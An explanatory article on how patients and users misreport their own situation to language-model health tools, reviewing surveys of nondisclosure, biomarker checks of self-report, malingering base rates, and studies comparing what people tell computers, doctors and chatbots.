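# Language models and users who lie, omit or exaggerate

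## What a falsified input is and which systems depend on one

A falsified input is an account a user gives of their own situation that they know to be false, incomplete or exaggerated. Companies and health services now use language models (computer programs trained on a very large body of text to produce text in reply to text) to process what people say about themselves. A patient describes a pain or a taxpayer describes a year's income, and the model writes a summary, gives advice or sorts the case by urgency. Most of this work relies on self-report, meaning information whose only source is the person it concerns, and some people do not tell the truth.

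The clearest cases come from medicine. Suppose a 58-year-old man takes nitrates for angina, a chest pain that comes on when the heart muscle gets too little blood. He asks an online service for sildenafil, the erection drug first sold as Viagra, but does not mention the nitrates.

The man is hypothetical, but the danger is well established. Nitrates release nitric oxide, which relaxes the blood vessels. Sildenafil acts on the same chemical pathway and strengthens this effect, so taking both can lower blood pressure to a life-threatening level. *SILDENAFIL tablets, for oral use* (2025), NuCare Pharmaceuticals' US label for its version of the drug, therefore rules out sildenafil for anyone who uses nitrates in any form, regularly or occasionally. The label gives no safe interval for taking a nitrate after sildenafil because none is known. Online sellers pass on the warning. Hims, in *Product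 Safety Information For Sildenafil*, tells buyers not to combine the two drugs, but leaves each buyer to work out whether the warning applies to him.

### Lies, omissions and mistakes

This man withheld information. Withholding means leaving out a relevant fact one knows, or denying it when asked. A falsified input can take other forms. Fabrication means stating a symptom, fact or purpose that does not exist. Exaggeration means reporting something real as worse than it is, and minimising means reporting it as milder.

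People mix these freely, and researchers who imitate them do too. Luo, Jiang and Wu (2026), in *MedDialBench*, tested how well models diagnose when the patient is difficult. They used a simulated patient, a language model with instructions to play a patient so that researchers can test another model. One of their cases is a man of 59 with a harmless kind of vertigo, in which a change of head position sets off a short spell of dizziness. In one script he plays down his nausea out of embarrassment and keeps quiet about what triggers the spells. In another he denies vomiting, admits it later, and stretches a three-minute spell to ten or fifteen minutes. For outright fabrication there is a second case, a patient whose real illness is a dangerous reaction to an antipsychotic medicine. The simulated patient complained of a pounding headache and a sore neck, neither of which was in the case file,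 and together with his real fever they pointed towards meningitis. (Luo and colleagues also count the denied vomiting and the stretched timing as "fabricating", which is wider than fabrication in the strict sense.)

An honest error, unlike a falsified input, is a false statement that the user believes because of faulty memory, misunderstanding or a wrong self-diagnosis. If the man of 58 thinks that a spray under the tongue doesn't count as a medicine, he can fill in a form wrongly without lying. Real cases can be borderline. The vertigo patient in the script leaves out how short his spells are because he thinks it irrelevant. He knows the fact but may not realize that his account is incomplete.

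The model receives the same words, "No regular medicines", from a man who is hiding his nitrates, one who forgot them, and one who takes nothing at all. Luo and colleagues sort patient behaviour by its effect on the conversation rather than by motive. Their "information pollution" category includes both invented symptoms and sincere misconceptions, because both introduce wrong facts, while "information deficit" covers what the patient holds back. This grouping is sensible for predicting what a model will conclude. It is less helpful for deciding what to do about the problem, because a clearer question can clear up a misunderstanding but may achieve nothing with a patient who already understood the question.

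Prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document to hijack a model, is a different problem from an untrue answer to an ordinary question.

### What the model has to go on

A modern language model's training text describes the dangerous interaction between sildenafil and nitrates many times, but it doesn't include which medicines this man takes. When he types his request, the model receives his message, standing instructions from the deployer (the clinic, pharmacy, company or agency that puts a model to work with users) and any other data the deployer has connected. If the deployer has connected no other data, his message is the model's only source of information about him.

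A more capable model has the same limit, because medical knowledge and reasoning can't supply a missing fact about one person. A better model may well think to ask about heart medicines. That would help a good deal if the man merely forgot to mention them, but his answer would still be a self-report.

Clinicians also depend on what patients tell them. Levy, Scherer and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence of and Factors Associated With Patient Nondisclosure of Medically Relevant Information*, note that a clinician may unknowingly prescribe a contraindicated drug to a patient who conceals a medicine, as in the sildenafil case but with a human prescriber. Most of the American adults they surveyed admitted to having kept something relevant from a clinician at least once.

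But a clinician usually has other ways of finding out. She can take his blood pressure, listen to his heart and order tests. She can check his record for a prescription entered by another doctor, and she may have known the man for years. If she prescribed the nitrates herself, his silence about them hardly matters. Each of these allows independent verification, which means checking a statement against a source other than the person who made it. This advantage comes from her situation, and a doctor who takes a telephone call from a stranger without access to the caller's record is not much better placed than a chatbot.

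These other sources can be necessary for a diagnosis even when the patient tells the truth. Luo and colleagues began with 107 cases from a set modelled on medical students' practical exams and had five leading models interview a cooperative simulated patient for each. In 22 of the cases, about a fifth, no model reached the right diagnosis, which the researchers attributed to a need for physical examination or imaging.

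In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) wrote 30 scenarios in two versions each, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as laboratory values and vital signs. They asked ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health tool, how urgently each patient needed care. In cases with a single right answer, the findings raised accuracy from 54.6 to 77.9 per cent. Most of that gain came from mild cases, where a normal test result stopped the tool from sending people to a doctor needlessly. In emergencies the findings did not help. The tool underestimated the urgency slightly more often when it had them, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

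The patients in the scenarios were truthful, so the experiment measures what extra facts add and provides little evidence about whether they would expose a lie. The results also depend heavily on the test format. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave several models an asthma emergency and varied only the form of the answer. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in none of 25 runs when it had to pick a letter from A to D, and in all 25 when it could answer in prose. They also point out that the original scenarios have a clinical precision no patient produces, and that real patients misreport but can answer follow-up questions. The overall finding that measured facts help is easier to believe than the exact percentages.

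### Three jobs

What a false account does next depends on the job the model is doing.

A summariser passes a falsified input on to its reader. The typical product is the ambient scribe, software that records a conversation between clinician and patient and drafts a note for the clinician to check and sign. Togunwa and Platt (2026), in *Ambient AI Scribes as Emerging Infrastructure in the Learning Health System*, name Nuance DAX Copilot and Abridge among the tools spreading through American hospitals, and cite one large medical group that generated more than 2.5 million notes within a year. In Britain, the survey *Ambient AI in primary care* found that 14 per cent of 1,003 general practitioners used a scribe in August 2025, mostly Heidi Health. A model can also condense a patient's answers to a digital intake form for the doctor to read before the appointment.

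Much of the worry about AI scribes concerns errors that the software itself introduces. Kuhn (2026), in *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation*, stresses that the draft is not a direct record of the visit, because the software turns sound into data, data into text and text into a note, and each step can change something. A falsified input can make the note wrong even when the software works perfectly. If a patient who wants sildenafil falsely says he takes no medicines, the scribe will accurately record what he said. Togunwa and Platt observe that clinicians often accept the output as "the note" unless a mistake is conspicuous, and that its contents then flow into registries, automated alerts and predictive models. A false "no regular medicines" is not conspicuous, and the next reader finds it in a medical record, perhaps with no sign that the patient was the only source.

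An adviser uses the false account as a premise for its advice. Consumer chatbots are the main example. *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that more than 300 million people a week bring health questions to ChatGPT. Suppose the man of 58 asks a chatbot what dose of sildenafil to start on and how long before sex to take it. The answers are dangerous for him, even though they may be entirely correct for the man he has described, and a physician who read the exchange afterwards would find no mistake in the reasoning.

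Access to records can narrow this gap. Since July 2026, OpenAI has let American users connect their medical records to ChatGPT, so a prescription for nitrates could in principle be available to the model when the user asks the question. However, connecting is optional, and OpenAI warns that the records may be incomplete or out of date. Users can also remove medicines they consider no longer relevant. This is reasonable, since old prescriptions can stay on file, but it means the list is not fully independent of the person it describes.

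Some advisers can also act. In Utah, one state pilot lets Doctronic's chatbot renew existing prescriptions after questions about medical history and a check against a national pharmacy database, according to ABC News's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). Another lets Nolla Health's system write initial prescriptions for acne, according to Bruce's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026).

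Triage means deciding how urgently someone needs help and from whom. A triage system ranks people by what they report, so a false account can affect other people, which it doesn't in the other two jobs. If one person exaggerates and moves up the queue, someone else waits longer, while a person who minimises their problem moves down and bears the risk alone. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* (Alamoudi, Gai and colleagues, 2026) reports that patients in England sent 8.3 million online consultation requests in October 2025, up from 2.7 million two years earlier, and that such systems increasingly use AI to route people before any clinician is involved.

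There is some evidence, though it is weak, that a milder account of symptoms can change the urgency ranking. In the experiment by Ramaswamy and colleagues, some versions of a scenario included a remark from family or friends that made light of the symptoms. In borderline cases, where doctors would accept either of two urgency levels, the tool's recommendation shifted in 32 of 240 responses with such a remark and in 8 of 240 without one. Only 21 of those 40 shifts were towards less urgent care, and 30 of the 32 that followed a remark stayed within the range the doctors considered acceptable. The remark seems to have made recommendations in borderline cases less consistent more than it made them less urgent. The symptoms described also stayed the same, whereas a patient who was minimising would describe them differently.

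There is even less evidence from real use. In a search up to November 2025, Alamoudi and colleagues found four prospective studies of AI triage with actual primary care patients. All four tested tools that follow fixed rules or decision trees rather than language models. Most of what researchers know about false accounts in language-model triage therefore comes from written scenarios and simulated patients.

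One product often does all three jobs. A person can ask ChatGPT whether a symptom is urgent, follow its advice for a week and then have it write a summary for the doctor. A single false statement at the start can affect the first answer, the advice and the summary.

Whether a service could catch men like the one who wants sildenafil depends first on the base rate, which here is the share of men ordering the drug who take nitrates and do not admit it. It also depends on the sensitivity of the service's test, which is the share of false accounts the test catches. The test's specificity, the share of true accounts it passes, determines how many honest customers come under suspicion.

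## How often patients misreport, and why

Any estimate of how many sildenafil customers hide their nitrate use has to start from broader evidence, most of it about what patients tell doctors. The widest-ranging figures come from two online surveys that Levy and colleagues ran in the United States in 2015. One had 2,011 respondents from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, with an average age of 36. The other had 2,499 respondents from a commercial survey panel, all at least 50, with an average age of 61.

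Levy and colleagues asked whether people had "ever avoided telling a health care provider" any of seven things. In the younger group, 81.1 per cent had withheld at least one, as had 61.4 per cent of the older group.

| What the patient had avoided telling | Younger group (%) | Older group (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreed with the recommendation | 45.7 | 31.4 |
| Did not understand the instructions | 31.8 | 24.3 |
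| Had an unhealthy diet | 24.5 | 20.3 |
| Did not take a prescribed medicine as instructed | 22.5 | 17.6 |
| Did not exercise, or not regularly | 22.2 | 21.6 |
| Took a certain medicine | 15.5 | 10.4 |
| Took someone else's prescription medicine | 13.9 | 8.8 |

The two most common items concern the conversation itself. A patient who nods at advice he means to ignore has misled his doctor, but he may have described his symptoms and medicines accurately. The relevant row for the nitrate case is the one on deliberately not mentioning a medicine, and its figures are far below the totals.

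People who had withheld something picked their reasons from a list. The most common was not wanting to be judged or lectured, chosen by 81.8 per cent of the younger group and 64.1 per cent of the older group, followed by not wanting to hear how harmful the habit was (75.7 and 61.1 per cent) and embarrassment (60.9 and 49.9 per cent). Many did not want to seem difficult or take up the clinician's time. Levy and colleagues did not list fear of being judged or lectured as a reason for hiding disagreement or confusion, so the figures for that reason cover only habits and medicines.

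"I didn't think it mattered" was the reason given by 38.6 and 32.9 per cent, and it is close to honest error. Levy and colleagues also cite an older review of cancer patients who used complementary medicine, in which between 20 and 77 per cent had not told their clinicians about it. A common reason was that the clinician had not asked.

The thirteen reasons in the published results do not include wanting something the clinician would otherwise refuse. This is a serious gap for anyone who sells or prescribes drugs online, because that desire is probably the main motive of a man who hides that he takes nitrates so he can get sildenafil.

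### What the totals can support

Neither group was a random sample of Americans. The survey also used the word "ever", so a single omission twenty years ago counts the same as a lie at every visit. In a commentary published with the survey, Arthur Elstein, a specialist in medical education at the University of Illinois, said this wording could overstate the problem, according to AJMC's *Most Patients Have Held Back the Truth From Doctors, JAMA Results Show*.

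Awesome Capital's *Patients Often Withhold Information From Providers* (2018), a repost of a news story, reports that Elstein also thought both groups included too many white, college-educated people and that the method favoured people who like internet surveys. He suspected that non-white patients might worry more about a clinician's disapproval. The data don't support this. White respondents in the younger group were more likely to have withheld something, and race made no clear difference in the older group. But the survey is weak evidence about non-white patients' fears because it under-represented them.

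The survey also relies on people to be honest about their dishonesty. Levy and colleagues expect that anyone who was less than truthful wanted to look better, which would make their totals too low. But the lifetime wording makes the figures too high as a guide to any single visit, so 81 per cent is not the chance that the next patient will lie. The survey offers no way to work out the net effect of these two biases.

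### Abuse, depression and suicidal thoughts

The percentages in the table also understate how often people with something to hide concealed it, because they include everyone who answered, even people who had never taken anyone else's medicine. *Assessment of Patient Nondisclosures to Clinicians of Experiencing Imminent Threats* (Levy, Scherer and colleagues, 2019), a further analysis of the same survey, avoided this problem by counting only people who had experienced depression, suicidal thoughts, abuse or sexual assault.

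Of the 1,292 such people in the younger group, 47.5 per cent had kept at least one of these experiences from a clinician, compared with 40.0 per cent of the 1,453 in the older group. People hid abuse most often, at 42 per cent in both groups. The figures for suicidal thoughts were 37.8 per cent in the younger group and 37.0 per cent in the older.

Embarrassment and fear of judgement were again common reasons, but practical consequences mattered much more than they had for diet or exercise. More than half the time, people said they did not want the information in their medical record, compared with about a third of the time for the everyday topics. More than half the time, they also wanted to avoid a difficult next step, such as taking antidepressants or seeing a therapist. Admitting to suicidal thoughts, unlike admitting to skipping the gym, may lead to treatment and a permanent entry in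 the patient's record.

To find its base rate of lying, an online seller has to multiply the share of customers who take nitrates by the share of those customers who deny it. Suppose, for illustration, that 2 per cent of customers take nitrates and 40 per cent of them deny it. The base rate is then 0.8 per cent. Lying can therefore be rare among customers as a whole even when it is common among those with something to hide.

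### Lies within the past year

In *Lying to your doctor*, O'Connor and Frias (2025) asked 158 Americans aged 18 to 35 and 149 aged 60 to 93 how often in the past year they had lied to their doctor about exercise, diet, alcohol, recreational drugs and cigarettes.

More than half of each age group had lied at least once about exercise, and more than half about food. The researchers had expected older people to be more honest on every topic, but younger people lied more only about drugs and cigarettes, and the two groups did not differ clearly on exercise, diet or alcohol. O'Connor and Frias suggest that young people feel more shame about smoking because they grew up when society already disapproved of it. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it.

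These rates are hard to reconcile with the earlier survey, in which only about 22 per cent of people had ever hidden a lack of exercise. Part of the gap may come from the wording, since a person who rounds two gym visits up to three has lied about exercise without hiding a lack of it. O'Connor and Frias also opened with a paragraph meant to make lying feel like a neutral topic, and they left out anyone to whom a topic did not apply. It is unclear which of these differences matters most, but a gap this large is a good reason not to quote either figure as the rate at which patients lie.

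O'Connor and Frias then described two kinds of routine check-up. In one, the doctor asks all the questions aloud. In the other, the patient first writes down any concerns in a questionnaire and the doctor then brings them up. Sixty per cent preferred to write first, including 67 per cent of the younger group and 53 per cent of the older. When asked which would make them more honest, 37 per cent chose writing, 24 per cent chose talking and 37 per cent expected no difference.

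Elstein had recommended much the same remedy, an impersonal questionnaire, because he thought a technical fix would be easier than changing how people behave. The doctor's manner may be part of the trouble. O'Connor and Frias cite earlier research in which about half the participants said a doctor had made them feel ashamed, and 16 per cent of those had later lied to avoid a repeat. But the check-ups in their own study were imaginary, and people are not always good at predicting when they will be honest. A doctor also reads the answers in both versions, so the study does not test how candid people are with a computer.

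### Checking answers against a measurement

All of this evidence depends on people reporting their own lies. Other researchers have asked people a question and then checked the answers with a measurement. Smoking is easy to check this way because the body turns nicotine into cotinine, which a laboratory can detect in urine or blood.

*A comparison of self-reported to cotinine-detected smoking status among adults in Georgia* covers 1,901 people in the country of Georgia who were asked whether they smoked and had their urine tested. Among those with a smoker's level of cotinine, about 75 per cent had said that they smoked, after adjustment for age and sex. The figure was 83 per cent for men and 39 per cent for women. A stronger stigma against women who smoke could explain the difference, though a urine test can't confirm that. Very few people said they smoked when the test indicated that they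 didn't.

In *Assessing tobacco use in Swedish young adults from self-report and urinary cotinine*, 3.5 per cent denied tobacco use that a urine test detected, while 10.0 per cent reported use that the test did not confirm. Of the second group, 88 per cent described themselves as occasional users. They were probably telling the truth, because cotinine disappears within days and they may have had none left when tested.

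Patients can err in both directions on the same question. *Impact of Smoking Ban on Passive Smoke Exposure in Pregnant Non-Smokers*, a study from the southeastern United States, compared women's answers about exposure to other people's smoke with the cotinine in their blood. Of the 433 women who reported no exposure, 51 had cotinine levels that indicated it. Of the 70 who reported exposure, 50 had levels that did not indicate it. Most of these women may have been mistaken rather than lying, since it is easy to misjudge how much smoke was in a room.

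Illegal drugs produce larger gaps. In *Feasibility of using breath sampling of non-volatiles to estimate the prevalence*, researchers took breath samples from 1,223 people on a night out. Of these people, 13.0 per cent tested positive for drugs, three times the 4.3 per cent who reported taking any in the previous 48 hours. For cocaine, 6.4 per cent tested positive and 1.7 per cent reported use. For cannabis, more people reported use (2.4 per cent) than tested positive (0.8 per cent).

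The cannabis result is probably due to the test, which can detect the drug for only about six hours, as *Prevalence and Misreporting of Illicit Drug Use among Electronic Dance Music Festivals* explains. The study also found that Swedish festivalgoers reported less drug use than tests detected, whereas Belgians reported more, mainly because of cannabis and ecstasy. The Belgians did take more drugs, judging by their higher rates of positive tests for cocaine and amphetamine, but they also seem to have been more willing to report it.

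*Validity of self-reported substance use* covers settings closer to a doctor's visit than a stranger's survey of partygoers. It compares a research study with ordinary health centres in Rafsanjan, Iran. In both settings, urine tests found more drug users than questions did. In the research study, 39.4 per cent of the people who tested positive for opium had admitted taking it in the past 72 hours, and none of those who tested positive for amphetamine had admitted taking it.

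Researchers in north-western Iran also found that non-users mostly told the truth and that many users did not. In *The validity of self-reported drug use with urine test*, they contrast this with earlier work in which 93 per cent of users were candid, and suggest that local attitudes may explain part of the difference. Their participants lived where drug use is socially unacceptable, whereas Turkmen communities elsewhere in northern Iran use opium as a traditional medicine, without stigma. American results are also mixed. The review *Sources of Error in Substance Use Prevalence Surveys* describes heavy under-reporting of cocaine and heroin use in Chicago, but also a national study in which most people aged 12 to 25 reported recent drug use accurately.

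Patients who misreport their use of a prescribed treatment usually overstate how closely they followed it. Researchers can check these reports with an electronic monitor, a container that records each time someone opens it. In *Adherence to home fortification with micronutrient powders in Kenyan pre-school children*, families reported high use for 83.9 per cent of the children, but the monitors recorded it for only 60.6 per cent. Counting the leftover sachets gave 86.3 per cent, which was no better than asking. Families can raise that figure by throwing sachets away to look conscientious, or simply by losing a few, so the count is not an independent check on what they report.

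*Motivational Interviewing Counseling to Increase Endocrine Therapy Adherence in Diverse Patients* found a similar gap among women on hormone-blocking treatment for cancer. Eighty-eight per cent said they had taken at least 12 of their last 14 doses, but according to the monitors, 31 per cent of the women with good self-reports fell below the 80 per cent threshold. The two measures are not quite comparable, because the answers covered two weeks and the monitoring lasted a year. Clinics still rely on asking patients. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2010) point out in *Correlation between adherence rates measured by MEMS and self-reported questionnaires* that insurance does not cover the cost of monitors.

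A report can disagree with a measurement without being a lie. *Assessment of rates of recanting and hair testing as a biological measure* cites researchers who attribute most errors in reports of drug use to forgetting, carelessness and misunderstanding the question, rather than to deliberate distortion. Forgetting is a less plausible explanation when the question covers only the past two or three days, so the Iranian and nightlife figures probably include more lying than surveys of lifetime use do.

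### Exaggeration and feigning

The patients described so far mostly hid or minimised something, but some people invent or exaggerate symptoms when illness brings a benefit. Psychiatrists call this malingering when it is deliberate and meant to gain something outside the illness, such as money, drugs or time off work.

About a third of those surveyed for *Prevalence Estimates of Symptom Feigning and Malingering in Spain* said they had feigned symptoms at some point in their lives, as did 34 per cent in an earlier Dutch survey. Many of the episodes were minor. *Detecting Malingered COVID‐19 Symptoms Using the Verifiability Approach* lists sick leave as the most common motive, at 36.3 per cent, ahead of social security benefits at 20.6 per cent and insurance claims at 15 per cent.

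Disability and injury assessments involve much larger sums, and researchers disagree about how many claimants feign. One camp puts the rate at 40 per cent, give or take 10 points, and the other at 15 per cent, give or take 15. *Base rates of malingering and symptom exaggeration* (2002), an influential early study, surveyed American neuropsychologists about 33,531 cases a year. They judged that malingering or exaggeration was probable in 29 per cent of personal injury cases, 30 per cent of disability cases and 8 per cent of ordinary medical cases. The survey had no outside check on their judgements.

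More recent evidence favours the lower range. *Invalid Response Set, Malingering, and Related Base Rate in Psychological Injury I* (2025) reviews 77 studies that used validity tests, which look for poor effort or implausible symptoms. The rates supported an estimate of 15 plus or minus 15% under both strict and lenient criteria. However, a range of 0 to 30% is too wide to be much use in estimating the rate at any particular office.

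Much of the dispute is over how many failed tests should count as underperformance. According to *Cognitive Underperformance in a Mixed Neuropsychiatric Sample at Diagnostic Evaluation*, between 15 and 49 per cent of adults assessed for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) appear to underperform if one failed test is enough, compared with between 9 and 19 per cent if several are required.

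Svete, Tindell and colleagues, in *A Retrospective Analysis of Rates of Malingering in a Forensic Psychiatry Practice*, classified 24.4 per cent of 1,300 people as malingering because they failed at least three scales. This threshold was less strict than it sounds, because there were twelve scales and several were parts of the same test. The researchers also assumed the motive from the legal setting rather than establishing it. People referred by their own lawyer had about half the odds of being classified as malingering compared with those referred by the opposing side. The two sides may well refer different kinds of cases, so a practice's rate depends partly on who sends it clients.

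Ordinary clinics have lower rates. Roor, Peters and colleagues (2023), in *Performance Validity Test Failure in the Clinical Population*, pooled 47 studies with 6,484 patients and found that 16 per cent failed a test of effort. In the four studies that excluded patients with something to gain, 10 per cent failed.

Even these figures may overestimate poor effort, because honest people sometimes fail. Roor and colleagues cite an average specificity of 90 per cent for good tests of this kind, so one in ten people who try their best will fail. A group in which everyone tried would therefore have a failure rate of 10 per cent, the same as in those four studies. With the average sensitivity of 69 per cent, a failure rate of 16 per cent corresponds to a true rate of poor effort of only about 10 per cent (0.69 × 10 plus 0.10 × 90 is roughly 16). The correction would be smaller for a test with higher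 specificity, but it is still a mistake to treat the failure rate as the proportion of patients who lie.

### Over-reporting without lying

Poor effort and overreported symptoms also have innocent causes. Merckelbach, Dandachi-FitzGerald and colleagues (2019), in *When Patients Overreport Symptoms*, argue that a narrow focus on malingering has drawn attention away from these causes.

Patients misreport partly because of how they are asked about their symptoms. The Association for Psychological Science's *Many Explanations for Why Patients Overreport Their Symptoms* describes an experiment in which people with mild brain injuries either recalled their symptoms freely or completed a long checklist. Those given the checklist consistently reported more symptoms. Patients may infer from a list which symptoms they ought to have, and a company's intake form could easily have the same effect if it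 is a long checklist. Carelessness is another cause. An estimated 15 to 20 per cent of people answer some online survey items at random or without paying attention.

Wrong information can also change what people believe about themselves. In another experiment, students rated how often they had common symptoms such as fatigue. Researchers secretly raised two of the ratings by two points on a five-point scale, then interviewed the students about their answers. Sixty-three per cent did not notice, and a week later these students rated the altered symptoms higher than the others. The researchers' changes had led them to misreport without meaning to. An AI summary could plausibly do the same by accident if it overstates a symptom and the patient reads it before the next appointment.

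Temperament also affects what patients report. Anxious people notice more symptoms, and depressed people remember more of them. People with alexithymia, who have difficulty identifying and describing their own feelings, may mistake ordinary tiredness or aches for signs of disease. Merckelbach and Dandachi-FitzGerald, writing for the Society of Clinical Psychology, report a moderate correlation (0.56) between alexithymia and over-reporting in 40 psychiatric outpatients who had no obvious motive to exaggerate.

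Patients may also exaggerate to get a doctor's attention, a motive missing from most of this research. A reader who had cared for several elderly people commented on the Association for Psychological Science's article that doctors often ignore a mildly described symptom, so patients learn to overstate it. This is one person's experience, but the exaggeration it describes is deliberate without being malingering in the usual sense, because the patient is really ill and only wants to be heard. Patients seem likely to do the same in a triage queue.

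### Why a uniform discount fails

Levy and colleagues recall the old medical lore that doctors should double the alcohol a patient admits to and halve the exercise. A designer could put a similar rule into a model's instructions. The rule is roughly right about the direction in which an average patient misreports at a routine check-up, but it is wrong for many individuals.

Doubling the amount patients say they drink overestimates how much honest patients drink and doesn't correct the reports of those who deny drinking at all. If one man drinks ten units a week and says so, and another drinks thirty but says he never drinks, doubling puts the first at twenty and leaves the second at zero. Patients who conceal a medicine usually deny taking it, so doubling wouldn't correct their reports either.

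A doctor can still learn something from the amount a patient reports, even if the exact number is wrong. *Self-reported and Point-of-Care Biomarkers of Substance Use Measures Among Older Adults* compared what people with HIV said about their drinking with a urine test for a breakdown product of alcohol. The two agreed in 81.7 per cent of cases, although much of that agreement would be expected by chance. But the more drinking people reported, the more likely they were to test positive.

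A better correction would also have to vary with the person and the setting. It would differ between men and women in Georgia, and between Swedes and Belgians at a music festival. Even the same patient could need opposite corrections at different times. Svete and colleagues note that people who want to return to work, keep a driving licence or carry a firearm may pretend to be healthier than they are. A man with a bad back might therefore exaggerate his pain to an insurer and later play it down to an employer.

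The incentive to lie also varies between questions on the same form. The 58-year-old man who wants sildenafil has no reason to lie about his height, but he does have a reason to lie about taking nitrates, because a truthful answer would stop him from getting the drug.

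## What people tell a machine instead of a person

Most surveys of lying patients ask what people tell a clinician, but a man who wants sildenafil may deal only with a web form or a chatbot. Psychologists have compared the two situations since at least 1969, and for decades their main finding was that people admit more to a computer. In 2026, however, a team led from Germany found that people described their symptoms less well when they thought a chatbot would read the description, which at first seems to conflict with the earlier finding.

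### Embarrassing admissions

Weisband and Kiesler (1996), in *Self Disclosure on Computer Forms*, pooled 39 studies that compared answers given on a computer with answers given on paper or to an interviewer. People disclosed more on a computer, with an overall effect size of d = 0.33, meaning that the difference between the average levels of disclosure was about a third of the typical spread between individuals. If disclosure follows a bell curve, the average person on a computer disclosed more than about 63 per cent of the people who answered another way.

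The computer's advantage was larger over face-to-face interviews (d = 0.62) than over paper forms (d = 0.20). It was also larger for sensitive questions, such as those about drug use or mental health (d = 0.35), than for other questions (d = 0.16). This pattern makes sense if people mostly fear another person's reaction.

The average depends partly on six of the 39 studies, which had outlying results. Without them, d fell to 0.21. The effect also shrank over time, from 0.63 in studies published up to 1982 to clearly less in those from 1992 to 1994. Weisband and Kiesler suspected that people had grown more aware of what might happen to their answers. But the effect was no smaller in students than in other adults, though students presumably knew computers better.

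The gaps can be much bigger for rare and stigmatised behaviour. In a 1995 American survey of adolescent males, Turner, Ku and colleagues randomly assigned 1,690 respondents to a paper questionnaire or an audio self-interview, in which a computer plays recorded questions and the respondent enters his answers. Estimates of sex between males and of injecting drug use were at least three times as high in the computer group.

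How much people admit probably depends more on privacy than on whether they are telling a machine. In *An Evaluation of Computer-Assisted Self-Interviews in a School Setting*, 368 adolescents in Minnesota admitted less on computers than on paper. Those who sat very close to other students admitted least.

When two survey methods give different counts of a sensitive behaviour, researchers usually assume the higher count is more accurate, which is reasonable but hard to confirm. *Comparison of the ACASI Mode to Other Survey Modes* (Phoo, Lobo and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 21 papers on sexual behaviour from Asia and sub-Saharan Africa. In 10 of 14 comparisons, people were more likely to report multiple partners to a computer than to an interviewer. But only five comparisons in the review checked the answers against a biological marker.

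### Who people think is listening

A computer form differs from an interview in many ways. *It's Only a Computer* (Gratch, Lucas and colleagues, 2014) isolated one of them, the belief that a person is listening. The researchers recruited 239 volunteers to talk with a virtual interviewer, an animated woman on a screen who asked about symptoms, nodded and expressed sympathy. They told some volunteers that artificial intelligence controlled her, and the others that a person in another room did. Regardless of what the volunteers were told, a person controlled her in some sessions and a program did in the rest.

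Volunteers who thought they were talking to a program scored lower on a questionnaire about fear of being judged than those who thought a person controlled the interviewer (16.5 against 18.6). They also scored lower on a questionnaire about how hard people try to look good (56.3 against 59.8, an effect size of d = 0.37). Whether a person or a program actually controlled the interviewer made no clear difference to either score. Gratch and colleagues report a d of 0.75 for fear of being judged, but the effect size calculated from their averages and standard errors is about half that.

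The analysis included only 154 volunteers, partly because the researchers dropped everyone who didn't believe what they had been told about the interviewer. The questionnaires also measured how people felt about disclosing things, not what they disclosed. According to *Reporting Mental Health Symptoms* (Lucas, Rizzo and colleagues, 2017), a journal article that Lucas and colleagues published in the same year as this study did find that people who thought the interviewer was automated disclosed more personal details.

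The 2017 experiments involved people with more to lose. American soldiers returning from a deployment complete an official health form. Their answers go into their military records, and a mental health problem recorded there can affect their careers. Lucas and colleagues asked 24 members of the National Guard three questions about post-traumatic stress on that form, on an anonymous version of it and through a virtual interviewer. The soldiers reported an average of 0.25 symptoms on the official form, 0.33 on the anonymous one and 0.79 to the interviewer.

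The anonymous form barely helped, so anonymity alone can't explain the interviewer's advantage. Lucas and colleagues credit rapport, but the interviewer's questions were also gentler and more open than the form's. When both used the same wording, in a second experiment with 126 service members and veterans, the gap narrowed. Participants reported an average of 1.21 symptoms to the interviewer and 1.05 on the form, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.08).

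### Thinner accounts of ordinary symptoms

The psychologists Moritz Reis and Wilfried Kunde and their colleagues published a newer experiment in *Nature Health*. According to the University of Würzburg's *Medical Information Provided to AI Is Often Incomplete* (2026), 500 people wrote reports of two common complaints, unusual headaches and flu-like symptoms. Some believed an AI chatbot would read their report, and others believed a doctor would. The researchers assessed how suitable each report was for judging the urgency of the case.

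Reports for the chatbot were less suitable and shorter than those for a person, averaging 228.7 characters against 255.6. Most participants were describing symptoms they didn't have, which is a weakness, but the effect also appeared among those who had the symptoms at the time.

A gap of 27 characters is enough for "It began suddenly on Friday", and a sudden onset can separate an emergency from an ordinary headache. But some of the missing characters may be greetings and thanks that people write to a doctor and not to software, so the messages' lower suitability for judging urgency is better evidence of missing medical detail than their length.

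Kunde suggests that many people expect AI to match their case to standard patterns and miss what is particular about it, so they see less point in going into detail. The University of Würzburg team also mentions that people may doubt a chatbot's diagnostic ability or worry about privacy. All three explanations are plausible, and each would call for a different remedy.

An experiment at the University of Oxford shows in more detail what people leave out. Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 British adults written scenarios, such as a 20-year-old student with a sudden, severe headache (*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, 2026). Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose a level of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups could consult a chatbot (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group could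 use whatever they normally used at home, such as a search engine.

The models named a relevant condition 94.9 per cent of the time when the researchers gave them the full scenarios directly. People who used the same models did so in fewer than 34.5 per cent of cases, which was worse than the control group. Part of the loss occurred when users described the scenarios to the models, which mentioned a relevant condition in only 66 to 73 per cent of conversations, depending on the model. The rest occurred because users often failed to pick the right suggestion from those the models offered.

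To find out why, Bean and colleagues read 30 of the 1,800 conversations that participants had with the chatbots. In 16 of the 30, the user's first message left out some of the necessary information. Seven of those 16 users mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked. Thirty conversations are too few to estimate reliably how often users omit information, and the models date from 2024, so a newer one might well ask better questions.

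These omissions were almost certainly not lies, since the participants were describing a fictional patient and had nothing to hide or gain. Most of them probably didn't know which details mattered, and a doctor would normally ask about those. One user does seem to have held facts back on purpose, but only to check the chatbot's suggestions against them afterwards.

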